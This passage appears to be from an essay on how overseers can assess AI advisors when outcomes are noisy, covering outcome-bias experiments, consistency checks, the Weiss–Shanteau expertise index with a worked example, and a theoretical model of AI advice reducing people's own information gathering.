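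Nobody appears to have tested overseers of AI on assessments made before the outcome is known. The closest evidence comes from Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, which had noisy outcomes. Principals may have responded more to effort when they judged before the roll. The timing of the judgment is probably the important factor, since neither outside judges nor a strategy agreed in advance stopped people from rewarding luck.

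Baron and Hershey's medical cases had suggested comparing decisions side by side as another remedy. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) expected side-by-side comparisons to make people fairer, but found that they made people less fair.

In one experiment, participants judged a person with fair intentions whose actions turned out badly, a person with selfish intentions whose actions turned out well, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results. In another experiment, people recommended how to divide money between investment managers, and results also biased them more when they evaluated the managers together.

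Sezer and colleagues found that people who compared both cases were better able to overcome the bias when the researchers drew attention to intentions before revealing the results. The design resembles a noisy field in that good intentions led to bad results and bad intentions to good ones. But an overseer has to judge an AI system's skill, and results may be harder to set aside when judging skill than when judging fairness.

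Francesca Gino is one of the paper's four authors, and other researchers have challenged the data in some of her other work. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled their data, the other three authors say that she did not collect the data for any of these experiments.

Side-by-side comparison has worked better elsewhere. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman found that people who evaluated candidates together focused more on individual performance, and less on group stereotypes, than people who evaluated them separately. Comparison may draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare. This helps when past performance predicts future performance, but hurts when the most visible difference is due to luck. An overseer choosing between two AI systems might therefore do better to assess each one separately, before seeing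 any returns, and then compare them.

### Checking advice without results

An overseer can detect some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system gives candidate A a 70% chance of winning a two-candidate election and later, in answer to a differently worded question, gives candidate B a 45% chance. The two probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. Subtracting 7.5 percentage points from each would bring the total to 100% and lower the total squared error by about 0.011, whoever won.

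An overseer can run many *consistency checks* of this kind. A central bank can't be more likely to raise interest rates by June than by September, because a rise by June is also a rise by September. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. If a system keeps failing such checks, its probabilities are unreliable, and the overseer can learn this in an afternoon instead of waiting years for results.

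The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a related way to measure expertise when there are no right answers to check against. They reasoned that an expert should judge different cases differently and should judge the same case the same way when it comes up again. Their measure is a ratio:

expertise index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an advisor's judgments vary between cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the advisor judges the same case again. Suppose two AI systems each estimate the chance that each of three companies will beat the index, then estimate it again without access to their first answers.

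| Company | First system's estimates | Second system's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| X | 38%, 42% | 40%, 60% |
| Y | 53%, 57% | 45%, 65% |
| Z | 68%, 72% | 50%, 70% |

One simple way to calculate the index is to divide the variance of the three averages by the variance between repeated estimates. This gives 225 ÷ 8, or about 28, for the first system and 25 ÷ 200, or about 0.13, for the second. The second system's estimates are of little use because they depend more on when someone asks than on which company the question is about.

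The first system may be no better. A program that gave higher probabilities to companies earlier in the alphabet would never contradict itself, and its index would be infinite. Consistency checks have the same weakness. A system that gives candidate A 80% and candidate B 20% passes, even if their chances are equal. Both methods only compare an advisor's answers with one another, so they can expose some bad advisors but can't identify a good one.

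Weiss and Shanteau's index can even favour the wrong advisor in a very noisy field. If no public information can predict which shares will beat the market, the best forecast is about the same for every company. An advisor who gives that forecast scores zero because they don't discriminate between companies, while one who consistently sees imaginary differences gets a high score.

These checks have a clear logic, but no one has tested whether showing them to overseers improves decisions. A trial of a similar display gives some reason for caution. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a photograph with written specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate results for the photograph and the specifications.

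The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the system was right, but participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement made no difference. Outcomes in this study weren't noisy, and in many real systems agreement between two sources would be some evidence that they are right. Still, an overseer who sees that a system has passed every consistency check may take this as proof of skill.

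Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not yet tested either idea.

### What the remedies cost

Writing a ten-minute assessment of each of 50 weekly predictions would take an overseer more than eight hours a week. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which making people think harder before they accepted advice reduced overreliance but took more effort. A firm might limit the work by reviewing a random sample of predictions, but reviewing only the failed ones would bring back outcome bias.

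Better advice can also have a hidden drawback, because people may stop looking for information of their own. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show this with a mathematical model in which everyone reasons perfectly. A person sees an AI system's advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision separately from the cost of the information.

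In the main example, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient who may have one of three conditions. Leaving the patient untreated is always worth 0.

| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the clinician finds tests worth paying for, treats about 23% of patients, and achieves an average decision quality of 0.364. The tests cost 0.244, which leaves a net value of 0.120.

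Now an AI system identifies every severe case perfectly. The clinician treats those patients without further tests, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to decision quality. Among the rest, one in three would benefit slightly from treatment and two in three would suffer harm. Treating them all would be a mistake, and testing to find those who would benefit is no longer worthwhile, so the clinician leaves them all untreated. Decision quality falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%, even though the AI system's advice is never wrong.

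The clinician's net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because testing now takes no effort, but the patients are worse off. The same conflict could arise in a firm that cares about the quality of decisions while its staff do the work of checking them.

When harmful advice of this kind is possible, decision quality in the model can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. Advice that is easier to interpret can also make decisions worse, because people rely on it sooner and investigate less.

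But when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a currency rising or falling, the model implies that AI advice never makes a perfectly rational overseer's decisions worse on average. A real overseer who overestimates the system could still make worse decisions by no longer reading central bank announcements.

Chen, Lin and Huang recommend that organisations record how often people still run tests, read files and look for other evidence after they see AI advice. Their paper is purely theoretical, so those records would also help show whether people behave as the model predicts.
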